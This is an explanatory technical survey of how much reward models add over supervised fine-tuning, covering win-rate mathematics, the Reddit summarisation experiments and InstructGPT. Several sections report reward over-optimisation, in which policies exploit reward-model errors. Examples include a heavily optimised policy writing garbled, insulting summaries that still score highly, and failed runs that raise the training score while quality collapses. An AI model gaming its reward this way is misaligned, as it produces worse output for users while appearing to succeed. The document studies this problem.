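# Reward models compared with supervised fine-tuning: how large the gain is and when it appears

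## Supervised fine-tuning, reward models and what a win rate measures

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Developers first pretrain it on a very large amount of text, much of it from the internet. The pretrained model can continue almost any document but does not reliably do what a user asks, so developers train it further in two ways to turn it into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers to instructions. The other method uses people's choices between answers. Developers train a separate network, the reward model, to predict those choices by giving each answer a single score, and then train the language model further so that its answers score higher.

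Developers usually apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before using a reward model, so the practical question is how much the reward model adds. Researchers have been measuring this since 2020, mostly with a win rate, which is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's. The gain varies a good deal between experiments, partly because of the mathematics of the methods and of the win rate itself. A toy case with only two possible answers shows this.

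### Imitation and its limits

π(y | x) is the probability that a model gives answer y to prompt x. Pretraining adjusts the network to make the text in its corpus as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log π(next token | preceding text). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

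SFT keeps the same loss and changes the data. The corpus now consists of prompts paired with demonstrations, which are example answers by a person or a stronger model:

SFT loss = −E[ log π(y | x) ]

Here E is the average over the demonstration set, and log π(y | x) is the sum of the log probabilities of the answer's tokens. For InstructGPT, built by Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, this set had about 13,000 training prompts.

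The loss is lowest when the model's distribution over answers matches that of the demonstrations. As Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, this means the model learns to imitate poor demonstrations too. If only one demonstration in ten is good, a perfectly trained model gives a good answer one time in ten. The loss also doesn't weight errors by importance, since it applies the same formula to an invented fact and an unusual choice of synonym. And the model always continues a human's text in training but continues its own in use, so small departures from human text can accumulate.

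*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the copying problem with a hypothetical misconception held by half of all people. A language model should have information about the misconception, but it should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

*RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes SFT as a behaviourist approach, since it replicates behaviour that people like without modelling why they like it, and describes learning from feedback as an attempt to recover the underlying objective. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives a more practical argument for reward modelling, which is that annotators often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, particularly for qualities such as tone or harmlessness, where no single response is correct.

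The strength of these arguments depends on the quality of the demonstrations. If all of them are excellent, a developer wants the model to match their distribution, and the first complaint no longer applies. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged that the expense of their data collection kept them from building the obvious control, an SFT baseline trained on an equivalent amount of high-quality human demonstrations.

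### From comparisons to a score

A preference comparison records which of two answers to the same prompt a judge preferred. To turn such records into scores, nearly everyone uses an assumption that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores, r:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

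The function σ is the logistic curve. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Fitting the reward model means making the recorded choices as probable as possible. With y⁺ for the preferred answer and y⁻ for the rejected one:

reward-model loss = −E[ log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) ]

A reward model is usually a copy of a language model whose last layer, which normally outputs token probabilities, is replaced by one that outputs a single number. Ouyang and colleagues got more comparisons from their labellers' time by asking them to rank four to nine answers per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per ranking.

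The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score does not change the result. A score of 2 therefore has no meaning on its own, and developers choose the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0.

The model also uses one scale for all judges. Liu and colleagues note that annotators differ in expertise, attention and values, and that ignoring this can bias the scores. A common fix is to multiply the score gap by a reliability number for each annotator, which helps with careless annotators but not when careful annotators want different things.

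### Reward minus KL penalty

Given a reward model, the naive plan is to train the language model (in this role researchers call it the policy) to score as high as possible. In practice they maximise the score minus a penalty for moving away from the SFT model, π₀:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models are identical. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for diverging from π₀. Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to stop the policy collapsing onto a single type of answer and to keep it near the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

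This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues state as follows:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy therefore multiplies each answer's SFT probability by an exponential of its reward. An answer with zero probability under the SFT model stays at zero, so under this objective, training against a reward model can only re-weight answers the SFT model could already give.

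Now the toy case. Suppose that for some prompt the SFT model gives a poor answer (reward 0) 90% of the time and a good one (reward 2) 10% of the time. With β = 1, the poor answer's weight stays at 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the good answer's weight becomes 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.74. Dividing each by their sum, 1.64, leaves the good answer at about 45%. Other values of β give other mixtures:

| Penalty weight β | Share of good answers | KL from the SFT model | Win rate against the SFT model |
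|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 10% | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 23% | 0.07 | 55% |
| 1 | 45% | 0.41 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 86% | 1.58 | 79% |
| close to 0 | 100% | 2.30 | 84% |

The last column assumes a judge who follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with even odds when both models produce the same answer. At β = 1 the new policy gives the good answer four and a half times as often as before, but it wins only 63% of comparisons because in just over half of them the two models give the same answer and the judge picks at random.

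### PPO, best-of-n and DPO

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, because it sums over every possible answer. Three approximations dominate the experiments.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the reinforcement learning algorithm that most early studies used. The training loop draws prompts, generates answers with the current policy, scores them with the reward model, and raises the probability of answers that score higher than expected. A clipping rule limits how far each update can move the policy, and an extra network predicts the expected score to reduce noise. PPO takes a lot of compute. Stiennon and colleagues used roughly 320 GPU-days of reinforcement learning for a model with 6.7 billion parameters. PPO can also fall well short of its theoretical optimum. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, calculated the win rate that each method should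 reach at its optimum, then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to check. SFT on preferred answers came close to its predicted win rate, while PPO fell substantially short. The gap remained when they replaced the learned reward model with the judge used to measure win rates, which suggests that the optimiser was the cause.

Best-of-n involves no further training of the policy. The SFT model writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest reward-model score. In the toy case, six draws return the good answer 47% of the time (1 − 0.9⁶), about the same as β = 1. The standard formula for the KL divergence from the SFT model is log n − (n − 1)/n, which grows very slowly, from around 1.8 at n = 16 to 5.9 at n = 1,000. However, the system must generate and score n answers for every prompt, so compute grows in proportion to n.

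Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does away with the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the exact solution around to express the reward through the policy: r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β log Z(x). The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the troublesome Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss that applies to the policy directly:

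DPO loss = −E[ log σ( β log( π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ) − β log( π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ) ) ]

The identity holds in the toy example. The good answer's probability rose from 0.10 to 0.451 and the poor one's fell from 0.90 to 0.549, so the difference between the two log ratios is 1.51 − (−0.49) = 2, the original reward gap. DPO takes little compute because it needs no sampling during training. However, Zhang and Ranganath show that a lower DPO loss does not guarantee a higher win rate. An update can improve the ordering of the stored pairs while shifting probability onto bad answers that the stored data never covered.

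### Over-optimisation

The analysis so far assumes the reward is correct, but a reward model's scores are estimates, and the exponential in the exact solution magnifies the effect of its errors as well as its accurate scores. Suppose the toy case has a third, worthless answer that the SFT model produces one time in a thousand, and the reward model wrongly gives it a score of 8. The policy then gives this answer about 4% of the time at β = 2 and about 65% of the time at β = 1.

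Over-optimisation occurs when raising the reward-model score further makes answers worse by the judge's standard. Stiennon and colleagues trained PPO policies with different KL penalties and had human labellers compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but stronger optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with what people preferred.

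Human labels are too expensive to trace that curve in detail, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a large "gold" reward model. They trained smaller proxy reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised against the proxies and tracked the gold score. The gold score followed d(a − b·d) for best-of-n and d(a − b·log d) for PPO, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy and a and b are fitted constants. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n formula is probably more than a fit to existing data, since they chose it using data up to n = 1,000 and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

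Three of their findings bear on comparisons with SFT. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from the reward model than one with 1.2 billion, although both peaked at nearly the same KL distance, so a stronger starting model has less to gain. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. In their set-up, the KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early and did not raise the peak, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

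Overoptimization can also occur without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the formula for overoptimization in PPO also fits DPO-style methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) relates how far a policy can safely be optimised to the number of comparisons, M. In a simplified model where true rewards are random draws from a bell curve, the paper proves that the gain over the starting policy grows no faster than the square root of the KL budget or of roughly log M, whichever is smaller. The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller budget would leave some of the information in the comparisons unused, while a larger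 one would risk over-optimisation.

They tested the data half of this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, training proxies on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 99.0% for log M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. On such a curve, more annotation adds little, because multiplying the comparisons by 500 raises √(log M) by only about 40%. The experiment used a model as its judge and re-weighted or selected samples without training a policy, so the result still needs checking against human preferences and real fine-tuning runs.

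### Two kinds of win rate

Zhang and Ranganath define a model's win rate against an opponent as the probability that the judge prefers the model's answer, averaged over prompts and both models' answers. They prove that, up to a rescaling of the judge's probabilities, it is the only measure that respects both the judge's preferences and how often each model gives each answer.

Published win rates are of two kinds, depending on the opponent. A head-to-head win rate compares the reward-trained model directly with the SFT model, and 50% means no gain. A win rate against a fixed reference compares each model separately with a third set of answers, and the gain is the difference between the two win rates. Stiennon and colleagues used the human-written summaries as their reference. Ouyang and colleagues used their largest SFT model, because its quality was near the middle of the models tested, and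 also ran some head-to-head comparisons.

The two kinds look alike on the page and are easy to confuse. Bradley–Terry offers a conversion through log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). If model A scores a against the reference and model B scores b, their head-to-head rate h satisfies:

log( h / (1 − h) ) = log( a / (1 − a) ) − log( b / (1 − b) )

If an SFT model wins 45% of comparisons against a reference and a reward-trained model wins 55%, their log odds are −0.20 and +0.20. The difference of 0.40 implies that the reward-trained model would beat the SFT model about 60% of the time. Near the middle of the scale, a ten-point gap against a reference therefore corresponds to about ten points above even head to head. The same gap implies a larger advantage near the ends of the scale, where scores of 85% and 95% imply a head-to-head rate of about 77%.

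This is an approximation, and sometimes a poor one. In the toy case with β = 1, the true head-to-head rate is 63%. Against a reference that always gives the poor answer, the two models score 54% and 67%, and the formula gives 64%. Against a reference that always gives the good answer, they score 16% and 29%, and the formula gives 69%. The judge follows Bradley–Terry exactly for every pair of answers. The error arises because a model's win rate is an average over many answers, and averaging does not preserve the logistic relationship.

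Real judges also deviate from the formula. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo judge 20 models against one another. GPT-4-Turbo's own answers tied with GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, so the formula predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would also beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. The observed figure was 72%. A four-point error is tolerable for a rough conversion, but rankings were less reliable. When the team used each of the 20 models in turn as the reference, only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. Small differences between two studies with different references therefore mean very little.

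A win rate of 100% isn't always possible, either. In the toy case, a policy that always gives the good answer beats the SFT model only 84% of the time, because the SFT model sometimes gives the good answer too and the judge sometimes picks the worse one. The maximum win rate falls as the SFT model improves. If the SFT model already gave the good answer 60% of the time, the perfect policy would win just 65% of comparisons. A modest head-to-head gain over a strong SFT model may therefore be most of the gain available, while the same gain over a weak one would leave a lot of room for improvement.

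In practice, judges disagree on roughly a quarter to a third of pairs. Ouyang and colleagues found that their training labellers agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, and a separate group of labellers on 77.3%. Stiennon and colleagues reported 73% agreement between researchers and 77% between labellers and researchers. When reporting how their reward model transferred to news summaries, they gave the agreement among labellers as 66.9%. Experts do not obviously agree more often. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes 5,651 pairs of research reports, each judged by three experts. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, with more agreement on law and science than on the arts and daily life. Many judges also favour longer answers, and agreement rates cannot reveal this shared bias.

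The paper on research reports treats its 71.4% as a practical upper bound for any model trained on those labels. That is a little too strict, because a predictor that always chose the answer most experts favour could match a single expert's verdict on 71% to 83% of pairs. The exact figure depends on whether disagreement is concentrated in pairs where experts split evenly or spread equally over all pairs.

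## Summarising Reddit posts: the first large gain and its repetitions

Reddit users often end a long post with a short summary headed "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues obtained the first large gain from a reward model using a public collection of about three million such posts, whose summaries served as ready-made demonstrations for SFT. An earlier OpenAI attempt had been disappointing. Its models mostly copied sentences from the post, and its labellers gave high marks to summaries the researchers thought were average.

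### Posts, labellers and models

The team removed duplicates, posts longer than 512 tokens and posts from forums a general reader would struggle to follow. That left 287,790 posts, which they used as prompts for reinforcement learning. For SFT they kept only the 123,169 posts whose summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long, so that summaries from different sources would be similar in length. About two-thirds of these posts concern relationships.

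The models followed the design of GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of that year. The SFT baselines ranged from 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, and the team trained the 1.3B and 6.7B versions further against a reward model. The baseline was strong. When the team applied the same SFT procedure to news articles, the 6.7B model slightly beat the best published systems of mid-2019 on ROUGE, a standard measure of how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one.

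About 80 contractors made 64,832 preference comparisons. They were paid by the hour, so working faster did not earn them more. Before reading the post, each labeller wrote down what they took the two summaries to mean, which exposed ambiguities that a reader who knew the post would miss. They then rated on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better.

The researchers collected comparisons in large batches and retrained the reward model on everything gathered so far. The final version's training data included more than 8,000 pairs written by earlier PPO policies, and so covered the kind of summary that optimisation produces. The reward model was the same size as the policy and started from the SFT model's weights. PPO then ran for a million episodes, each consisting of one summary and one score. The 1.3B policy ended at a KL divergence of 18 from its SFT starting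 point, and the 6.7B policy at 14, whereas best-of-n reaches only 5.9 at n = 1,000. KL divergence is a poor guide to quality across methods, though, because labellers found PPO and best-of-n summaries about equally good at the same average reward-model score, even though PPO had moved further from the SFT model.

### 61% against 43%

Labellers preferred the 1.3B reward-trained model's summary to the human-written one on 61% of posts, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times as large.

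The 18-point difference between these two figures is the gain from adding a reward model minus the disadvantage of having a tenth of the parameters. If a larger SFT model is at least as good as a smaller one, the gain at equal size is at least 18 points. Both figures are win rates against a fixed reference, and converting them through log-odds implies that the small reward-trained model would beat the large SFT model roughly 67% of the time.

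The choice of reference also matters, because a model that perfectly reproduced the way Reddit users summarise their own posts would win only about 50% of comparisons against their summaries. (Always choosing the likeliest next token, as the team did at test time, could push an SFT model somewhat higher.) Of the 18-point difference, 11 points lie above 50%. Better imitation of the same demonstrations would not easily have produced those 11 points, but better demonstrations might have. The experiment shows that preference data added a lot to a model trained on summaries that people had written quickly and for free. It had no SFT baseline trained on costly, high-quality demonstrations, so it doesn't show whether the preference data was worth more than the same labour spent on writing.

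A small mistake also favoured the reward-trained models. The researchers trained the SFT baselines with lower-precision arithmetic and forgot to correct this before the human evaluation. They estimate that the effect on the loss was equivalent to changing the model size by less than 20%, which is far less than a factor of ten.

The 6.7B reward-trained model did better still, beating the human summaries 70% of the time according to *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the web page that accompanied the paper. Labellers also rated summaries from 1 to 7 on coverage of the post's important points, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The reward-trained models beat the SFT baselines on all four, with the largest gain in coverage. Labellers gave a perfect overall score to 45% of the 6.7B reward-trained model's summaries, compared with 20% of the 6.7B SFT model's and 23% of the human-written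 ones.

One example illustrates what the labellers were rewarding. A 20-year-old man asks for tips before his first proper date, a trip to the beach. The SFT summary covers the date, the beach and the question of what to bring. The reward-trained summary adds that it is his first date ever, that they are cycling there and that he is nervous. The SFT summary is accurate but leaves out the reason he is asking.

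ROUGE scores would not have shown this gain, because on Reddit posts the reward-trained models scored slightly lower than the SFT models. Labellers preferred the summary with the higher ROUGE score in about 57% of pairs of SFT summaries and about 50%, no better than chance, of pairs of reward-trained summaries.

### How much of it was length

The reward-trained summaries were also longer. OpenAI reports that labellers tended to prefer longer summaries and that the policies converged to the longest length allowed. Coverage improved more than any other axis, and it is also the axis that extra words help most.

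Stiennon and colleagues corrected for summary length with a logistic regression that predicted which of two summaries a labeller would prefer, given which models wrote them and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. Setting that logarithm to zero gives the predicted preference for summaries of equal length. With this correction, the 6.7B reward-trained model's win rate against the human summaries fell from 70% to about 65%. Length explained about a third of the gap between that model and the 6.7B SFT model. The reward-trained model also outperformed the SFT model at every summary length they plotted.

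The correction is reasonable but rough. It assumes that a given increase in length helps every model's summaries equally, and it can't separate a labeller who likes long text from one who likes the additional facts in it. If labellers mostly like the additional facts, the corrected figure understates the gain. There is some evidence of a preference for length itself, because PPO was raising the score from a reward model that favoured length more than people did. The team had people make small edits that improved existing summaries. When the edit made a summary shorter, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the 6.7B reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

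### News articles

The researchers also gave their Reddit-trained models news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, without further training. Labellers rated the results from 1 to 7:

| Source of the summary | Mean length (characters) | Mean overall quality |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7B, SFT on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |
| 6.7B, pretrained only | 142 | 4.60 |
| 6.7B, SFT on Reddit, then reward model | 175 | 5.25 |
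| 6.7B, SFT on news | 300 | 5.40 |
| Human-written highlights | 314 | 5.54 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on Reddit posts did not improve news summaries, which scored slightly below the pretrained model's. The reward-trained model scored 0.84 points higher than the SFT model and came within 0.15 points of a model fine-tuned on news summaries, with summaries a little over half as long as that model's. This is good evidence that the reward model learned something about summaries in general as well as features specific to Reddit.

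OpenAI goes further and says that, at equal length, the reward-trained model's summaries rate higher than the human-written highlights. The support for this claim is much weaker. The model's summaries averaged 175 characters with a standard deviation of 30, so the highlights' length is more than four standard deviations from that average and the two ranges barely overlap. The highlights are also a weak baseline, because labellers preferred the article's first three sentences to them. When the researchers examined 20 cases where that preference was strong, 13 of the highlights had left out a key point and 10 contained information that wasn't in the article.

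### Pushing the reward harder

Among PPO policies trained against an earlier 1.3B reward model, human preference first rose and then fell as optimisation became stronger. A penalty weight of 0.10 gave a KL divergence of 3.8 from the SFT model, 0.07 gave 9.4 and 0.05 gave 19. The most strongly optimised policy reached a KL divergence of about 250.

Given a post by a 28-year-old who wonders whether he is too old to take up gymnastics, a heavily optimised policy begins its summary: "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Insults follow. The reward model gave such text a high score because it had not been trained on anything like it.

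According to OpenAI, the best summaries had about the same predicted reward as the top 1% of human-written ones. This suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a reward model shouldn't be trusted once its scores leave the range of its training text. It also means that a figure like 61% or 70% applies only to the point where training stopped, and that stopping at a different point with the same reward model could have produced a policy that lost to SFT.

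Quality also peaked when the team used best-of-n to maximise ROUGE, but earlier and at a much lower level than with the learned reward models. The reward model also becomes less informative as the policy improves. The 6.7B reward model agreed with labellers on 69.7% of pairs written by the SFT model, but only 62.3% of pairs written by the reward-trained one.

### An open reproduction

Outsiders couldn't fully reproduce this work for some time, because OpenAI had kept its larger models private and PPO is sensitive to details that papers tend to leave out. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the pipeline in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, using Pythia, a family of open models, at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They used the same Reddit data, KL penalty weight (0.05) and number of episodes (one million). They ran four random seeds at each size and used one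 learning rate throughout, whereas OpenAI had searched for a good rate at each stage.

GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, replaced the human labellers as judge. It compared each summary with the human-written one, with the two presented in random order. The PPO win rate rose with model size, and the best 6.9B model won nearly 80% of the time. The 2.8B and 6.9B models both beat the 1.3B model that OpenAI had released. PPO models also beat SFT models at every summary length, and their win rate rose as summaries got longer, as it had with the human labellers.

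The paper lists more than 20 implementation details. Several of them concern how a summary ends:

- Reward models learn a meaningful score only at the token that marks the end of the text. At every other position the output is almost always negative and has no meaning.
- A summary that never reaches its end token therefore has no valid score. The fix is to give every such summary a fixed score of −1, which also discourages rambling.
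- Many developers use the end token to pad short examples to a common length as well. The training code then ignores it, and the model never learns to stop.

Huang and colleagues turned off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, because it changes the token probabilities from one pass to the next and distorts the ratios that PPO relies on. They used the reward model's weights as the starting point for the network that predicts the expected score. They also tried rescaling the rewards within each batch, which gave shorter summaries and a lower win rate, but the difference in win rate mostly vanished when they compared summaries of equal length.

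Two of the 1B runs failed. They reached KL divergences of around 50 and 85 and scored higher on the training objective than the successful runs, yet GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time. Some of these summaries ran whole sentences together without spaces. The problem seems to be the 1B reward model. On held-out pairs, it agreed with the human labels 62.8% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the 6.9B reward model. It agreed with GPT-3.5 only about 40% of the time, which is below chance, while the larger reward models did so on 73% and 77% of pairs.

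Huang and colleagues also found that the pretrained model would have chosen most of the tokens in the fine-tuned models' summaries, with the exceptions clustered at the beginning and end. They conclude that the ability to summarise comes mostly from pretraining.

### The gain at equal size

*REBEL* (2024), which proposes an alternative to PPO, reports SFT and PPO results at the same model size, which the original experiment lacks. It uses Pythia models on the same Reddit data, with GPT-4 as the judge, 600 test posts and three seeds. *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* (2026), which also proposes an alternative to PPO, repeated the 2.8B comparison with GPT-4 as the judge. The win rates below are against the human-written summaries, and the last column applies the log-odds conversion.

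| Source | Pythia model | SFT | After PPO | Implied PPO win rate against SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *REBEL* | 1.4B | 24.9% | 51.7% | 76% |
| *REBEL* | 2.8B | 28.2% | 67.4% | 84% |
| *REBEL* | 6.9B | 45.2% | 77.6% | 81% |
| *Value Gradient Flow* | 2.8B | 48.5% | 57.3% | 59% |

In the 6.9B row, *REBEL* takes the 77.6% from Huang and colleagues, who used GPT-3.5 as the judge, and the 45.2% from its own GPT-4 evaluation. Part of the gap between the two figures may therefore come from the change of judge.

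The two 2.8B rows are harder to explain. The base model, dataset and judge are nominally the same, but PPO gains 39 points in one row and 9 in the other. Two-thirds of that discrepancy comes from the SFT models, whose scores are 20 points apart. Random variation can't account for this gap, since the standard deviation across seeds for this model in *REBEL* is about 2 points. The gap might come from differences in the length of SFT training, the way the models sampled their summaries or the wording of the judge's instructions. Stiennon and colleagues, for instance, had found that sampling at low randomness made summaries noticeably better.

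The ranking of methods also differs between papers. In *REBEL* the 2.8B PPO model beats the DPO model by 14 points, but in *Value Gradient Flow* it loses by 4. The PPO model in the second paper may have been poorly tuned, since on a separate dataset of assistant conversations PPO scored 45.5%, slightly below the SFT model's 46.2%. Researchers proposing a new method have little reason to tune the old one carefully, and PPO performs badly without careful tuning. Any gain quoted from this benchmark should come with the SFT win rate, because a large gain may only reflect a weak baseline.

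Google researchers later reused the data to test whether an AI model could replace people in labelling the preferences.

### Very small models

In *REBEL*, PPO helped at every size from 1.4B up, which leaves open how weak a starting model can be before the gain disappears. Haque, Islam and Karray (2026), in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, trained five models of 70 to 410 million parameters on simple children's stories, news articles and Wikipedia. Each of the 15 combinations had its own SFT model, reward model and PPO run.

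Three of the 15 combinations improved significantly after PPO. The 410M and 360M models both gained on children's stories, with win rates over SFT of just under 60%, and the 360M model gained on Wikipedia, at 56.5%. The Wikipedia gain is marginal, because with 15 tests at the 5% level, a result that strong could easily turn up by chance. The 410M model got significantly worse on Wikipedia, at 39.9%. The other combinations had win rates between 45% and 53%.

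Haque and colleagues attribute the pattern to the fluency of the SFT model, which they measure by perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better). They suggest using PPO only when perplexity is below 20 and the reward model gives a clear signal. All three gains occurred below 20, but five other combinations below 20 showed no significant gain, and three of those got slightly worse. None of the five models improved on news articles, although their perplexities ranged from 12.7 to 70.3. Two models had nearly the same perplexity on Wikipedia, 24.4 and 25.4, but PPO did not change the first and made the second worse. Fluency may be necessary, but it is not enough. Haque and colleagues give no threshold for a clear signal, so any failure can be blamed on an unclear one afterwards.

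The measurements are also weaker than those in the Reddit experiments. The researchers generated the preference data automatically, using real text as the preferred answer and a damaged copy as the rejected one. They damaged the copies by cutting them short, shuffling their sentences or substituting text from another example. A reward model trained on such pairs learns to detect this damage, which an SFT model's own output may not contain. The researchers calculated the win rate from the same reward model's scores, with no independent judge, so any measured gain might be over-optimisation. PPO also ran for only 250 steps of 32 answers, or about 8,000 answers, compared with a million in the Reddit experiments.

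Some failures at this scale are bugs. In one common software set-up, the weights PPO was supposed to update were frozen without warning, so training appeared to run normally but the model did not change. In another case, low-precision arithmetic made PPO's probability ratios overflow. A developer who hits either bug could easily conclude that reward models don't work on small language models.

These results are compatible with Gao, Schulman and Hilton's finding that a stronger starting model gains less from a reward model. A model that almost never writes a good story produces almost nothing for a reward model to reinforce, while one that nearly always does has little left to gain. The experiments also varied different things. Gao and colleagues changed the size of the policy and kept the reward models the same. Haque and colleagues built each reward model from the SFT model it was meant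 to improve, and the Reddit experiments paired each policy with a reward model of its own size. In both cases a weak policy always came with a weak reward model, so we can't tell which of the two limited the gain.

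## InstructGPT: three stages compared by human labellers

In the Reddit experiments the task was narrow and the demonstrations were free. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues applied the same three stages (SFT, reward model, PPO) to almost any request OpenAI's customers might type, and paid people to write the demonstrations. They called the resulting models InstructGPT. They also trained policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters with a single 6B reward model, so the size of the reward model no longer varied with the size of the policy.

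### Prompts, labellers and data

OpenAI sells access to its models through an API, which lets other programs use them, and customers can also try the models by hand on a web page called the Playground. Most of the prompts came from the Playground, where a notice told users that OpenAI might train on their data. Customers seldom gave instructions to plain GPT-3, so contractors wrote the first prompts. OpenAI trained an early supervised model on these prompts and released it in early 2021, and customers then supplied instructions by using it.

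The same group of about 40 contractors wrote demonstrations, ranked answers and judged the finished models. OpenAI chose them with a screening test that checked, among other things, how often they agreed with the researchers' rankings and how well they wrote answers to sensitive prompts.

| Stage | Training prompts | Written by labellers | Sent by customers | Human input per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
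| SFT | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | One written answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of four to nine answers |
| PPO | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | None |

The test prompts came from customers, though not the same customers as the training prompts. Customer prompts made up only 11% of the SFT prompts, against 80% of the reward model's and all of PPO's. Some of PPO's advantage may therefore come from practice on customer prompts, which the SFT model would also have got from more demonstrations on such prompts. The 11,295 figure also overstates the number of distinct instructions, since the team often built several SFT examples from one labeller's instruction by changing the accompanying worked examples.

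The demonstrations were short, with a median length of 18 tokens for labeller-written prompts and 39 for customer prompts. In one example, the task was to write a shopping list from a stuffed zucchini recipe. The labeller wrote a single line of nine ingredients, the first misspelt "ucchini". The 175B InstructGPT model's answer is more detailed but less faithful to the recipe. It begins with a stray baking instruction and then lists ten items with quantities, including a pound of ground beef, although the recipe gives no amount for the beef.

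The reinforcement learning stage, PPO, ran for 256,000 episodes with a KL penalty weight of 0.02. At 175B it used 60 petaflop/s-days of compute (one is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day), compared with 4.9 for SFT and 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. That is about twelve times as much as SFT but less than 2% as much as pretraining. A 175B reward model might have predicted preferences better, but its training was less stable and it would have greatly increased the compute needed for PPO.

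### Which model each percentage refers to

In the best-known result, labellers preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT model to the 175B GPT-3. This result and the 85% figure that people often quote with it both compare a model trained with all three stages to one trained with none, so neither shows how much the reward model added to SFT.

GPT-3 was also a handicapped opponent, since it tends to continue an instruction rather than follow it. The team therefore included a prompted version, with a prefix of worked examples in front of each instruction. Two of the researchers spent an hour each looking for good prefixes, and the reward model's scores decided the winner. These are the main results at 175B:

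| Model | Opponent | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | GPT-3 | 85% ± 3 |
| InstructGPT | GPT-3 with worked examples | 71% ± 4 |
| InstructGPT | "Our baseline" | 73.4% ± 2 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN | "Our baseline" | 29.8% ± 2 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 | "Our baseline" | 26.8% ± 2 |
| InstructGPT | GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN | 78% ± 4 |
| InstructGPT | GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 | 79% ± 4 |

FLAN and T0 are public collections of language tasks with instructions attached. The baseline in the middle three rows is almost certainly the 175B SFT model, because Ouyang and colleagues mention "our SFT baseline" in the same sentence as those figures and use the 175B SFT model as the reference in their chart of win rates by model size. If so, 73.4% is the head-to-head gain from adding a reward model.

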